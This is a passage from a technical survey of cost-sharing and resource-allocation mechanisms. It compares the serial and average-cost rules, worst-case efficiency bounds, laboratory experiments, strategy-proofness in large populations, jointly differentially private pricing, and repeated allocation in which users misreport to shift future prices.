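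The better rule depends on how much users differ. In the standard example with two users, the serial rule produces more surplus than the average-cost rule if the smaller θ is more than about 61% of the larger one, and less otherwise. When θ = (2, 10), surplus reaches its maximum of 25 if user 1 gets nothing. User 1 orders nothing under the average-cost rule, but under the serial rule it orders 0.67 units because its first units are almost free, which reduces the surplus to 22.67.

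The users are likely to disagree about the rule. With θ = (6, 10), user 1 gains more under the serial rule (6, compared with 3.48 at average cost), while user 2 gains more at average cost (20.55, compared with 18 under the serial rule).

### Taking turns at the marginal cost

The serial rule also works when users report their valuations. The planner can collect each user's reported θ, calculate the orders users with those values would place in equilibrium, and bill them accordingly. In the standard example, truthful reporting is then a dominant strategy.

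*Incremental cost sharing* (Moulin, 1999) studies a family of rules in which the planner offers one unit at a time in a fixed sequence of turns, and each user either pays the current marginal cost for the unit or stops. When marginal cost rises, these rules prevent both individuals and groups from gaining by misreporting. The serial rule is a limiting case as the units become very small.

With θ = (6, 10), the two users take turns buying small increments until each has 2 units. The marginal cost is then 4, which is also what another unit is worth to user 1, so user 1 stops. Each has paid 4. User 2 continues until it has 4 units and the marginal cost is 6, paying another 10. A user who overstates its θ only adds purchases that cost more than they are worth to it, and a user who understates its θ misses increments worth buying.

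Externality payments would achieve the full surplus of 25.33 here, but the planner would keep 8.67 and the users would get 16.67. The serial rule produces a total surplus of 24, all of which goes to the users. If the planner cannot return its profit, the users as a group are better off with the serial rule, even though it is less efficient.

### How much surplus a cost-sharing rule can lose

Moulin (2008), in *The price of anarchy of serial, average and incremental cost sharing*, calculated the worst-case ratio of equilibrium surplus to optimal surplus for these rules. Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden, in *Worst-Case Efficiency Analysis of Queueing Disciplines*, rederived his results for quadratic costs with a single proof. The proof also covers mixtures, in which each user's bill is a weighted average of its serial and average-cost bills. A router can implement a mixture by running two queues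 and sending each packet to one at random. The table shows the share of the optimal surplus that each rule guarantees.

| Users | Average cost | Serial | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 75% | 80% (average cost alone) |
| 3 | 66.7% | 65.2% | 68.7% |
| 4 | 57.1% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| 10 | 30.8% | 46.9% | 48.1% |
| 40 | 9.3% | 35.4% | 35.8% |

With N users, the guarantee for average-cost sharing is 4/(N + 3). The serial guarantee falls much more slowly, roughly as 2/ln N. A planner can therefore choose average-cost sharing for two or three users but has a strong reason to avoid it for dozens.

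As under Kelly's rule, the worst cases occur when each user values all its units equally. With a cost of X²/2 and two users, average-cost sharing does worst when a unit is worth 8 to user 1 and 10 to user 2. They order 4 and 8 units, for a surplus of 40, while the optimum gives 10 units to user 2 and none to user 1, for a surplus of 50. The serial rule does worst when the values are 5 and 10. The users then order 2.5 and 7.5 units, for a surplus of 37.50. The total load of 10 is optimal, but a quarter of it goes to user 1, who values each unit half as much as user 2 does. Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden prove that the serial rule's total load is always optimal when each user values all its units equally, so the whole loss comes from how the units are divided between the users.

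Harks and Miller extend the bound for average cost from a single resource to networks. With N users, the guarantee of 4/(N + 3) holds whenever the average cost is a convex function of the load. If only the total cost is convex, they can guarantee only 1/N. The guarantee is higher for identical users, at 4N/(N + 1)². For ten identical users that is 33%, while the actual figure in the standard example is 52%.

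### Exact recovery or full efficiency

A planner who may collect more than the cost can eliminate the loss by charging each user its incremental cost, C(X) − C(X − xᵢ). One more unit then adds C′(X) to a user's bill, so each user faces the true marginal cost. Harks and Miller prove that every equilibrium is optimal under this rule, even in networks. In the standard example, the planner collects 11.11 more than the cost.

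Moulin's *An efficient and almost budget balanced cost sharing method* (2010) shows that a rule for n users can have optimal equilibria and recover the cost exactly only if the cost is a polynomial of degree n − 1 or less. Such a rule therefore requires at least three users when the cost is quadratic, for the same reason that the rebates on externality payments required three.

When κ = 1, one such rule for three users charges user i

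xᵢ²/2 + xᵢ(xⱼ + xₖ) − xⱼxₖ,

where j and k are the other two. If all three have θ = 10, each orders the optimal 2.5 units and pays 9.38, and the bills add up to the cost of 28.13.

Because of the last term, a user who orders nothing receives money. Suppose someone who doesn't need the resource joins the two users in the standard example. The two users pay 16.67 each, as they would under incremental charges, and the newcomer receives the 11.11 left over. The planner would have to restrict who can join, or people would sign up just for the payment. The serial and average-cost rules never pay anyone, which is one reason their guarantees are weaker.

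### Rules that know more about the system

Planners often run several resources, and each user chooses which to use. In *Optimal Cost-Sharing in General Resource Selection Games* (2014), Gkatzelis, Kollias and Roughgarden study users with fixed demands, so the aim is to minimise total cost. They consider rules that charge users exactly what each resource costs, always have an equilibrium, and set the bills for each resource independently of the others.

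The Shapley value has the best worst-case guarantee among these rules. It charges each user the cost they would add on arrival, averaged over all possible orders in which the users could arrive one by one. For a cost of κX²/2, this gives the same bills as average-cost sharing. With other cost functions the two can differ, and average-cost sharing may then have no equilibrium.

Information about the rest of the system can improve the guarantee. *Resource-Aware Cost-Sharing Mechanisms with Priors* (Gkatzelis, Pountourakis and Sgouritsa, 2021) considers users who each assign one job to a machine. Earlier researchers had shown that a rule based on which other machines are available can keep the total cost within a constant multiple of the minimum when all costs are convex or all are concave. For some other costs, the multiple must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of users.

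This obstacle disappears if two of the participants are known, for any costs that do not jump too sharply from one job to the next. The rule gives those two users special bills that encourage them to steer the others towards a nearly efficient assignment. If only the probability that each user will show up is known, the multiple grows with the logarithm of the expected number of users. These rules may charge more than the cost, and they treat users unequally. Gkatzelis, Pountourakis and Sgouritsa suggest rotating the roles over time for fairness.

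### What people do in the laboratory

Chen ran the first experiment to compare the serial and average-cost rules, with 484 participants. They played in pairs, and each player ordered from 1 to 12 units. Each unit was worth 16.1 to one player and 20.1 to the other, and the total cost was the square of the number of units the pair ordered. In equilibrium, the players order 4 and 6 units under the serial rule, which yields 87.6% of the maximum surplus, and 4 and 8 units under the average-cost rule, which yields 83.7%.

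In one treatment, players saw the full table of payoffs and met a new partner in each of eight rounds. By the last round, 89% chose the equilibrium order under the serial rule and 81% did under the average-cost rule. Chen found no significant difference in equilibrium play between the rules.

In the other treatments, which lasted 150 rounds, players knew only their own past orders and payoffs, and the gap between the two rules was now large. When partners changed every round, players chose the equilibrium order 47% to 67% of the time under the serial rule, depending on the session, and 15% to 17% of the time under the average-cost rule.

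Chen also tested what happens when one player can change its order only every five rounds. When players pay average cost, the slower player can in theory gain by committing to 12 units, which leads the other to order only 2. Under the serial rule, committing first brings no advantage. In the experiment, players paying average cost rarely reached the predicted orders. Under the serial rule, players chose the equilibrium orders less often when one of them was slower, but this had no significant effect on efficiency.

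Chen and colleagues later repeated the comparison with 240 participants in groups of four, each with a different value per unit. They played 50 rounds with random regrouping. The table gives the range across sessions for both experiments.

| Experiment | Equilibrium play, serial | Equilibrium play, average cost | Efficiency, serial | Efficiency, average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, full information | 47–93% | 58–90% | 81–87% | 78–83% |
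| Chen, own payoffs only, new partners | 47–67% | 15–17% | 79–82% | 61–66% |
| Chen and colleagues, full information | 41–63% | 20–27% | 84–87% | 58–66% |
| Chen and colleagues, own payoffs only | 14–27% | 14–18% | 73–77% | 49–63% |

With four players, the serial rule did better than average-cost sharing even under full information, probably because the players could no longer read the equilibrium off a simple table. The serial rule with limited information was also more efficient than average-cost sharing with full information. When players saw only their own payoffs, those with the lowest values settled fastest, as expected, because each user faces a fixed problem once the smaller users stop changing their orders.

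The efficiency percentages for the four-player experiment understate the difference in surplus between the two rules. Chen and colleagues added fixed payments so that both rules would pay the same in equilibrium, and these payments were larger under average cost. The percentages count them in earnings but not in the maximum that earnings are divided by. A fairer comparison is with each rule's own equilibrium, where efficiency on the same scale would be 96% for the serial rule and 94% to 98% for average cost. With full information, serial groups fell about 10 points short of their equilibrium figure and average-cost groups about 30 or more.

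In both experiments, the serial rule also had the better equilibrium before counting fixed payments, so neither experiment tests cases like θ = (2, 10), where average cost should do better. Chen and colleagues' simulations of other environments suggest that the serial rule keeps its advantage when each additional unit is worth no more to a user than the one before, but not when it is worth more.

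Two related experiments give mixed results. Razzolini, Reksulak and Dorsey (2004), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Serial Cost Sharing Rule*, found that the rule led to almost efficient allocations after some learning, though each participant played against three computerised users. Gailmard and Palfrey (2005) tested the serial rule on a different kind of resource, a public good from which the provider can exclude people who do not pay. They found that voluntary contributions with proportional rebates were significantly more efficient than the serial rule.

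## When a large population makes truthful reporting nearly optimal

Externality payments and the serial rule make truthful reporting the best choice by changing what users pay. A planner with many users may be able to keep a simpler rule that computes the marginal-cost price from the reports and charges it for every unit. Users understate their valuations under this rule to lower the price, but one report among thousands barely changes it.

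### How fast the gain shrinks

Suppose that capacity grows with the population, so that κ = 2/N, and that all users but one report truthfully. If the remaining user raises their report by 1, the price rises by a = κ/(1 + Nκ) = 2/(3N). If they report truthfully, they receive x = θ − p units and have a payoff of x²/2.

If the user understates its θ by s, the price falls by as. At the new price the user would like x + as units, but it receives s fewer than that, which costs it s²/2. Its payoff is therefore

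½[(x + as)² − s²].

This is highest at s = ax/(1 − a²), where the gain over truthful reporting is

a²x²/(2(1 − a²)).

As a fraction of the truthful payoff, the gain is a²/(1 − a²). With θ = 10 for everyone, the price is 6.67 and x is 3.33 for any N, which gives these results:

| Users | Best report if the others are truthful | Gain from misreporting | Gain as a share of payoff | Surplus lost if everyone shades |
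|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.75 | 0.69 | 12.5% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 9.78 | 0.025 | 0.45% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 9.98 | 0.0002 | 0.0044% | 0.0005% |

With N users, the size of a user's most profitable lie shrinks as 1/N, and so does the benefit per unit of lying, so the total gain from lying shrinks as 1/N². The fraction a²/(1 − a²) also measures how strongly one user's best report depends on any other user's report. With 100 users this dependence is small, so a user has little reason to predict what any other user will report.

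Truthful reporting can become nearly optimal even if capacity does not grow. If κ stays at 1, the gain from misreporting is 1/(N(N + 2)) of the payoff, or about 0.01% with 100 users. But each user then receives only 0.1 units, so the payoff is tiny.

The result depends on no user being large. Suppose a factory replaces 50 of the 100 users and has the same total demand. The factory's price impact is small but applies to 167 units. It can gain 12.5% by understating its demand, just as one of two equal users can. Fifty households can gain as much if they coordinate and each report 8.75. A planner should therefore consider the largest user's or coalition's share of demand as well as the number of users.

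### Strategy-proofness in the large

The idea that a large population weakens the incentive to lie is several decades old. Roberts and Postlewaite (1976) studied economies in which a planner collects everyone's preferences and sets prices that equate supply and demand. They showed that truthful reporting is approximately optimal in a large economy if prices vary continuously with the reports. Hammond (1979) showed that it is exactly optimal with a continuum of traders, each too small to affect prices.

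Later papers proved similar results for particular auctions and matching systems, each with its own definition of "approximately". *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) proposes a single definition that covers most of them. Suppose the other users' reports are drawn independently from a full-support distribution, meaning one that gives every possible valuation some chance. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if, for every such distribution and any small amount ε, truthful reporting comes within ε of the best possible payoff once the population is large enough.

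| Criterion | Truthful reporting must be | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant strategy | exactly optimal for any N | any reports by the others |
| Approximate dominant strategy | within ε of optimal for large N | any reports by the others |
| Strategy-proof in the large | within ε of optimal for large N | any full-support distribution of reports |
| Approximate Bayesian Nash | within ε of optimal for large N | the one distribution that everyone expects |

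Unlike a Bayesian equilibrium, the new criterion allows users to have wrong beliefs about the others' valuations. But it assumes that no user knows exactly what the others will report, which seems reasonable if each user has only a rough idea of how much demand there will be and no way to find out more.

Azevedo and Budish prove that a mechanism meets the criterion if it is envy-free, meaning that no user would rather have another user's allocation and payment than its own. Charging everyone the same price per unit has this property when each user receives its preferred amount at that price. The proof, in their *Appendix to “Strategy-Proofness in the Large”* (2018), splits the gain from a false report into two parts:

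- what the user would gain by receiving what that report normally brings, if the overall mix of reports stayed the same, and
- what the user gains by changing the mix.

Without envy, the first part cannot be positive. In the standard example it is a loss of s²/2, because the user buys s units too few at an unchanged price. The second part is the benefit of the lower price, ½[(x + as)² − x²]. The two parts add up to the gain calculated above.

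For envy-free mechanisms in general, the appendix bounds the second part by showing that one report hardly changes the probability of any particular mix, because the others' reports are random. The bound on the gain shrinks at a rate of almost 1/√N, so a hundredfold increase in the population cuts it about tenfold. The same increase cuts the gain in the standard example about ten-thousandfold. The general bound is weaker because it also covers mechanisms in which a single report can make the price jump.

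### A capacity limit can leave one user pivotal

A hard capacity limit does little harm in the standard example. It makes the marginal cost curve vertical, which raises a to 1/N, but the gain from misreporting is still only 0.01% with 100 users. When one user asks for more, the price rises a little and the others give up a few units.

This protection disappears if the others do not respond to the price. In an example that Azevedo and Budish use, every bidder in an auction wants exactly two units, worth $100 each, and there are two units per bidder. Everyone pays the highest price at which demand at least equals supply, or nothing if there is no such price. With 1,000 bidders and 2,000 units, truthful bidders pay $100 per unit and gain nothing. If one bidder asks for a single unit, demand falls to 1,999, the price drops to zero and that bidder gains $100.

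The same would happen with a million bidders of this kind. Price impact is 1/(1/C″ + Σ1/|vⱼ″|), and here every term in the denominator is zero, however many bidders there are. The planner cannot supply another unit at any price, and no other bidder would give one up at a price below $100.

Uncertainty about demand restores the incentive to be truthful. Suppose there are 202 units and 100 other bidders, each equally likely to want one unit or three. A bidder who wants two units can change the price by asking for one only if the others want exactly 200 in total. The probability is about 8%, and it falls to 0.8% with 10,000 other bidders. Asking for one unit also gives up a second unit that would have been free 46% of the time, and on average it lowers the bidder's payoff from $92 to $54.

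The uncertainty has to concern the part of demand that sets the price. If a bidder knows that the others all want two units and is unsure only whether they value a unit at $100 or $200, that bidder can still bring the price down to zero. Azevedo and Budish require full support to exclude such cases, which they consider unrealistic because the bidder would need very detailed information. A planner whose users all have the same rigid demand, such as identical machines that each need a fixed amount of power, should take such cases more seriously.

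### Rules that even a price taker would game

A large population removes a user's influence on the price, so it encourages truthful reporting only if users misreport to influence the price. When reports are free, users exaggerate to receive more of the resource, which they can do without affecting the price. With κ = 2/N and the others truthful, exaggerating raises a user's payoff from 27.78 to 50, whether there are two users or a million.

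Pay-as-bid auctions have a similar flaw. If the planner allocates units as before but charges each user the value it reported for them, a truthful user pays everything its units are worth and gains nothing. A user that takes the marginal cost of 6.67 as given does best by reporting 8.33, halfway between that cost and its true θ, for a payoff of 2.78. When everyone underreports in this way, the reports settle at 7.5 and each user receives 2.5 units. The surplus is 6.25% below the optimum, and adding users does not reduce the loss.

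People need little knowledge to misreport under such rules. A bidder needs only a rough forecast of the clearing price. In the Boston mechanism for school places, which favours pupils who rank a school first, parents only need to know which schools are popular.

The evidence that Azevedo and Budish review fits this distinction. Studies of government debt auctions found considerable shading when winners paid their own bids, but negligible shading when all winners paid the same price, even with as few as 13 bidders. Under the Boston mechanism, some parents strategically ranked less popular schools first, while others wasted their top choices on schools their children could not get into. Students also misreported their preferences in Harvard Business School's course draft, in which they took turns choosing courses. This left them worse off than if everyone had been truthful, and some did not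 misreport in the way that would have served them best.

However, some people misreport their preferences even under rules that make truthful reporting a dominant strategy for them. In a survey, some doctors said they had done this in the US residency match. Laboratory studies also find misreporting under such rules, but significantly less than under rules that are easy to manipulate.

The University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School replaced a manipulable course-allocation system with Course Match, which is strategy-proof in the large. Students report their preferences, and the software uses each student's budget of artificial money to buy the best schedule they can afford at the clearing prices. Truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy, but according to Azevedo and Budish this did not worry the administrators. The training manual told students, "You cannot influence the clearing price",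 since each was only one of 1,600.

A planner can often use the revelation principle to turn a manipulable rule into one that is strategy-proof in the large. In the pay-as-bid example, the planner would ask for true valuations, infer their distribution from the answers, and submit the equilibrium report for each user, such as 7.5 for θ = 10. Azevedo and Budish prove that this approximately reproduces any Bayesian equilibrium outcome in a large population if the outcome varies continuously with users' beliefs. Users no longer need to strategise, but the outcome is as inefficient as before, so the planner in the example still allocates too little.

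### Adding noise so that no report matters much

When the users' own uncertainty is not enough to discourage misreporting, the planner can add random noise. Suppose the planner in the auction with 1,000 identical bidders adds a random number with a standard deviation of 40 to total demand before setting the price. A bidder who asks for one unit instead of two now raises the chance of a zero price only from about 50% to 51%. Its average payoff falls from about $100 to $51, so it does better by reporting truthfully.

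The drawback is that the noise sometimes makes the planner set the wrong price. If demand exceeds capacity by 30 units, the noise hides the excess 23% of the time, and the planner sets a price of zero. With a million bidders, the same amount of noise would still be enough to make truthful reporting nearly optimal, and an error of a few dozen units would be negligible.

Noise is useful only where the price would otherwise jump. In the standard example, if a user understates its θ by s, a noisy price would still fall by a·s on average, so the average gain from misreporting would be the same as without noise.

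Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, introduced a general version of this method called joint differential privacy. It requires that one user's report have little effect on what everyone else receives. For any two reports r and r′ by user i, and any set S of outcomes for the other users,

Pr(S if i reports r) ≤ e^ε · Pr(S if i reports r′) + δ.

When ε and δ are small, the other users' outcomes reveal almost nothing about user i's report. Ordinary differential privacy would also apply this condition to user i's own outcome, which would make it impossible to give users what they ask for.

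Kearns and colleagues use an example to show why a large population may need such protection. Many people choose between the beach and the mountains. Each prefers one of the two but also likes company, so there is one equilibrium in which everyone goes to the beach and another in which everyone goes to the mountains. A mediator recommends the beach to everyone if beach lovers are a minority, and the mountains otherwise. If mountain lovers have a majority of one, any one of them can switch the recommendation to the mountains by refusing to take part, which raises their payoff from 5 to 10. One person's answer to the mediator can therefore change everyone's destination, even though one person's trip has almost no effect on anyone else.

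Joint privacy does not guarantee truthfulness by itself. Users who pay nothing would still exaggerate, however little they affected the others. The planner also has to give each user the best available outcome for the preferences they report. Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Jointly Private Convex Programming*, do this with noisy prices. One of their examples is an electricity company that controls its customers' air conditioners on a hot day and has to keep total demand below capacity. Customers could lie about when they are home to get more cooling. The method works as follows:

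1. The planner announces a price for each limited resource, such as power in a ten-minute interval.
2. It computes each user's preferred allocation at those prices, using only that user's report.
3. It measures how far total demand is above or below each limit, adds random noise, and raises or lowers the prices accordingly.
4. After many rounds, it averages the prices and allocations. Any user whose average allocation is worse than their favourite at the final prices by more than a tolerance α gets the favourite instead.

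A user's report affects others only through the prices, and the noise limits how much one report can change the distribution of those prices. Once the prices are fixed, a truthful user gets an allocation within α of the best. Hsu and colleagues show that a lie can therefore raise a user's expected payoff by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small amount that depends mainly on α. With ε = 0.01, the factor is about 1.01. This bound holds whatever the others report, so truthful reporting is approximately a dominant strategy.

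The planner pays for this in accuracy. Before the adjustment in the last step, the total overload is roughly proportional to

(number of shared limits) × (largest effect of one user) / ε,

and the loss of surplus is proportional to the same quantity. Halving ε to discourage lying roughly doubles both. A smaller α also costs more, because the planner then has to move more users to their favourite allocations, which can overload the resource further. The number of users enters only through a logarithm, so the error becomes a negligible fraction of the total as the population and capacity grow. If exceeding a limit is unacceptable, the planner can often set some capacity aside in advance.

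Noise can also help a planner who cannot charge users. According to the survey *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013), a mediator can recommend actions in a large game with N users so that reporting truthfully and following the advice is an equilibrium to within 2ε + α, where α is of the order of 1/(ε√N). Adding noise lowers ε, which makes lying less profitable but also makes the advice worse. The best balance is for ε to shrink as N^(−1/4). The total error then shrinks at the same rate, so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many users.

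*An approximately truthful mechanism for electric vehicle charging via joint differential privacy* (Han, Topcu and Pappas, 2015) applies the method to vehicle owners who might misstate their charging needs. *Approximately Truthful Multi-Agent Optimization Using Cloud-Enforced Joint Differential Privacy* (2015) extends it to other optimisation problems in which participants might report a false state. For example, homeowners might misreport their power use to save money.

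### Large-population models as approximations

A large population can also simplify the design of the rules. Mean-field analysis replaces the N users with a continuous population, in which each user responds to the distribution of everyone's behaviour but has no effect on it. The planner solves this simpler problem and applies the solution to the N real users, which introduces an error.

*Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (Corecco, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) bounds that error for a planner who chooses prices or other rules to get the best result once users reach an equilibrium. If payoffs and the planner's objective vary smoothly with the population's behaviour, both what a user could gain by deviating and how far the planner's result falls short of the prediction are at most proportional to 1/√N. The earlier bound for price takers shrinks faster,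 as 1/N, because users in that model do not behave randomly. Here, chance makes the actual mix of users differ from the expected one by about 1/√N.

Auctions are not smooth, because a slightly higher bid can turn a loser into a winner. Corecco and colleagues obtain the same rate for a sequence of auctions by excluding one situation, in which nobody bids a certain amount and the expected number of higher bids equals the number of items. In the mean-field model, a bidder who switched to that amount would never win. In a real auction, the bidder would win about half the time, when there were fewer higher bids than items. The model's error does not shrink as N grows. It cannot occur if every possible bid has some chance of being made, a condition much like full support in strategy-proofness in the large.

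Their algorithm finds good rules by simulating users learning to play the mean-field game and calculating how a small change in the rules would alter the outcome. They use it to set fees for spots on a crowded beach, where people want to be near the bar but away from each other. They also use it to train a neural network that sets how many items to sell in each round of an auction and what winners pay. The network raised more revenue than a first-price auction. With about 100 bidders, actual revenue was already very close to the mean-field prediction. The guarantee is weaker for long auctions because, in the worst case, the error bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

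The mean-field limit can fail to describe how some users behave, even when the error is small on average. *A Resource Allocation Game and its Equilibrium Strategies* (Lee, 2026) studies a planner who fills the smallest requests first and refuses any that exceed the remaining capacity. Users know their own demand and the distribution of everyone else's. They gain nothing by asking for more than they need, but a smaller request is more likely to be filled.

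In the simplest large-population limit, total demand is certain. The planner grants every request up to some threshold, and users with greater demand ask for the threshold amount. If demand is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 and requests are free, the threshold t satisfies

1 − e^(−t) = capacity per user.

With 0.8 units per user, t is 1.61, and the 20% of users who want more than t understate their demand however large the population is. They gain from this without influencing anything, like bidders in a pay-as-bid auction. With one unit or more per user, there is no threshold, and everyone requests exactly what they want.

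But the total demand of 100 such users has a standard deviation of 10, so it exceeds a capacity of 100 almost half the time. Lee accounts for these fluctuations with a second-order approximation that treats the total of the smaller requests as normally distributed. Under this approximation, users request their full demand only up to 3.53 units. By Lee's formula, the planner grants a request of that size about 91% of the time, compared with always in the first-order limit.

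Once demand exceeds 3.53, requests rise more slowly than demand, at the rate that keeps the expected payoff constant, until demand reaches 5.03, and then stay flat. Neither of the simpler strategies is an equilibrium in this range. If everyone with demand above 3.53 requested all of it, they would do better to request less, and if they all stopped at 3.53, some would do better to request more. Lee calls the equilibrium strategy "chattering" because it is the limit of switching ever faster between raising the request one for one with demand and not raising it at all.

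The first-order limit is correct for the roughly 97% of users whose demand is at most 3.53, but wrong for the largest users, whom the planner is also most likely to refuse. With a capacity of 120, requests keep rising up to 17.28 units, and only about three users in 100 million want more than that.

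## When the allocation is repeated and reports move future prices

Many planners reallocate the same resource every hour or day and base each new price partly on earlier demand. A user may then gain by misreporting, even if truthful reporting is best in every round taken alone. The misreport leaves the user worse off in the current round but lowers the price it pays in later rounds.

### A price that follows past use

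Suppose a planner has a budget for total use over many rounds but doesn't know what future demand will be. Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020), in *The Best of Many Worlds*, analyse the standard way to stay within such a budget. The planner keeps a running price for the resource, called a multiplier or dual variable, and updates it after each round. In the simplest version,

next price = max(0, price + η·(use − target)),

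where the target is the budget per round and η sets the size of the step. The price rises when use is above target and falls when it is below. If requests are truthful and come independently from one unknown distribution, the regret, meaning the shortfall from the best allocation in hindsight, grows only as √T over T rounds. No method can guarantee a slower rate.

Two rounds with the users from the standard example show how a user can gain from a false report. The target is 6 units per round, the first price is 6, and η = 1/2. The planner gives each user a number of units equal to its report minus the price, and charges the price for each unit. Since the planner sets the price before the users report, truthful reporting is best within each round, as it was with a linear cost.

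If both users are truthful, each buys 4 units in the first round. The load of 8 is 2 above target, so the price rises to 7 and each user buys 3 units in the second round. If user 1 instead reports 8 in the first round, it gets only 2 units, which reduces its payoff from 8 to 6. But the load is now on target, so the price stays at 6, and user 1's payoff in the second round rises from 4.5 to 8.

| First-round reports | Prices | Loads | User 1's total payoff | User 2's total payoff | Total value of the units |
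|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 (both true) | 6, then 7 | 8, then 6 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 115 |
| 8 and 10 | 6, then 6 | 6, then 8 | 14 | 16 | 114 |
| 7 and 7 | 6, then 4 | 2, then 12 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 103 |

User 1's best response to a truthful user 2 is to report 8. If user 2 lowers its first-round report by one unit, user 1's best report falls by a third of a unit, so both report 7 at the equilibrium of this two-round game. This response is larger than the 1/8 in the one-round game with a marginal-cost price, and it comes entirely from the effect on the second round's price. All three rows use 14 units in total and lead to a price of 7 in the third round, so the planner can't tell from its budget whether anyone has lied.

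### Patient users and one-time users

A user can gain this way only if it returns and cares about later rounds. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller who offers one buyer an item at a new price each round and tries to learn the most profitable price. A buyer who rejects every price above some small amount teaches the seller to charge that amount, and benefits sooner when the seller's algorithm is better at learning.

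Amin and colleagues measure the buyer's patience by adding up the weights it puts on all the rounds. If each round counts 90% as much as the one before, the sum never exceeds 10, however long the game. They prove that the seller's regret, measured against the revenue from a truthful buyer, must grow at least in proportion to this sum. The survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) gives a lower bound of one twelfth of the sum. The seller therefore loses a constant fraction of its revenue to a buyer who values all rounds equally, no matter how many rounds they play.

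If a new buyer arrives in each round, prices can depend on past behaviour without giving anyone a reason to lie. *Welfare and Profit Maximization with Production Costs* (2011) introduced this approach for a seller whose marginal cost rises with each unit sold. The seller posts prices, and each buyer chooses what to buy on arrival. *Welfare Maximization with Production Costs* (2014) shows that such prices can achieve as large a worst-case share of the optimal surplus as any online algorithm.

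### Making a lie cost more than it gains

In *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025) design a mechanism for users who return. In each of T rounds, the planner can give one indivisible item to one of K users, whose private values for it lie between 0 and 1. Serving a user also consumes publicly known amounts of several limited resources, such as energy or staff time, and total use of each must stay within a budget. Values and consumption vary independently from round to round. The users know the distributions, but the planner does not. Each user discounts later payoffs by a factor γ < 1 per round.

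In this model, a false report has a direct effect on who gets the item now and an indirect effect on later prices. Ordinary one-round externality payments deal only with the direct effect. Dai and colleagues combine them with two other measures:

1. The planner divides the rounds into blocks, called epochs, and changes resource prices only between epochs.
2. In most rounds, it subtracts from each report the cost of the resources that the user would consume, at current prices. The user with the highest remainder wins and pays its own resource cost plus the second-highest remainder.
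3. In an epoch of E rounds, each round has a 1/E chance of being a test. The planner then picks a random user and a random price between 0 and 1, and sells the item to that user if its report is at least the price.
4. After each epoch, the planner updates the prices from total past use. It refuses any allocation that would exceed a budget.

Suppose one resource has a price of 0.5 per unit. User A reports 0.9 and would consume 0.8 units, and user B reports 0.6 and would consume 0.4 units. After subtracting the price of each user's consumption, the remainders are 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, so A wins. A pays 0.8, which is B's remainder of 0.4 plus 0.4 for the units A consumes. This is the lowest report with which A would still have won, so A cannot gain in the current round by misreporting.

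The tests make lying costly. If a user's value is 0.6 and it reports 0.8, a random price between 0.6 and 0.8 makes it overpay. If it reports 0.4, a random price between 0.4 and 0.6 makes it miss a profitable purchase. A report that is wrong by d costs the user d²/2 on average when it is tested, or d²/(2KE) in any given round. A lie can affect prices only after the epoch ends, so with m rounds left its future benefit is at most γᵐ/(1 − γ). Large lies are therefore worthwhile only near the end of an epoch.

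Dai and colleagues prove that the mechanism has an equilibrium in which reports are almost always nearly truthful. With high probability, each user's report is within 1/E of the user's value in all but a few rounds of each epoch, and the number of exceptions grows only logarithmically with E. They do not show that this is the only equilibrium or that users would find it.

The guarantee also needs long epochs. With five users and γ = 0.9, the two bounds above rule out lies larger than 1/E only when about 240 or more rounds remain in the epoch. This condition holds for most of a 1,000-round epoch. But in a 1,000-round game, the basic version of the mechanism has epochs of only 10 rounds, so the bounds rule out nothing. Actual gains from lying may be much smaller than the bound, so users could still be fairly truthful in shorter games.

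### What slower price updates cost

Freezing prices reduces the incentive to lie but slows the planner's learning. With L epochs, the loss from slow learning can be as large as T/√(2L), while misallocations and tests add a loss roughly proportional to L. The best balance is about T^(2/3) epochs, which gives a regret of about T^(2/3). *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) obtains the same rate in a different problem, where the planner estimates users' costs from answers to questions about their preferences.

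Dai and colleagues improve on this rate by predicting demand. Because past reports are nearly truthful, the planner can calculate what users would have consumed in earlier epochs at any proposed price. The right price and predicted consumption depend on each other, so the planner looks for a price consistent with the consumption it predicts at that price. This reduces regret to about √T, and no method could do much better even if users were truthful. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret falls from 10,000 to 1,000. Both versions always stay within the budgets, and both rates also hold when the planner has several identical units per round and users' marginal values diminish.

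To test the basic version, Dai and colleagues simulated users who learned how to report by playing the same 1,000-round game 1,000 times. In five settings, two standard methods achieved between 52% and 82% of the best possible total value, and the new mechanism between 81% and 89%. In one setting, the rank correlation between users' values and their reports was at most 0.06 under the standard methods and 0.75 under the new mechanism. But the standard methods charged nothing, so users could gain by exaggerating. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the loss came from attempts to influence later prices.

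A further experiment isolates that motive. One user consumes one resource and all the others consume a second. If the first user underreports, the others win more often, the price of their resource rises, and later allocations favour the first user. With the payments alone, the mechanism achieved 92.6% of the best possible value. Freezing prices within epochs lowered this to 90.7%, and adding random tests lowered it to 89.3%. The full mechanism made reports more truthful, raising the rank correlation from 0.30 to 0.34, and it chose the right user at current prices in 53.5% of rounds instead of 45.9%, but in this setting the added protection still reduced value overall. A planner with a short horizon might reasonably start with the payments and add the other measures only if manipulation proves harmful.

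Dai and colleagues tested the version with predictions in four settings. It raised total value by 2.4 to 4 percentage points in three of them and reduced it by 3.7 points in the fourth, where a small price change altered many allocations at once and the approximate search for a consistent price worked poorly. Finding such a price efficiently in general is still an open problem.

### Sequential allocation without payments

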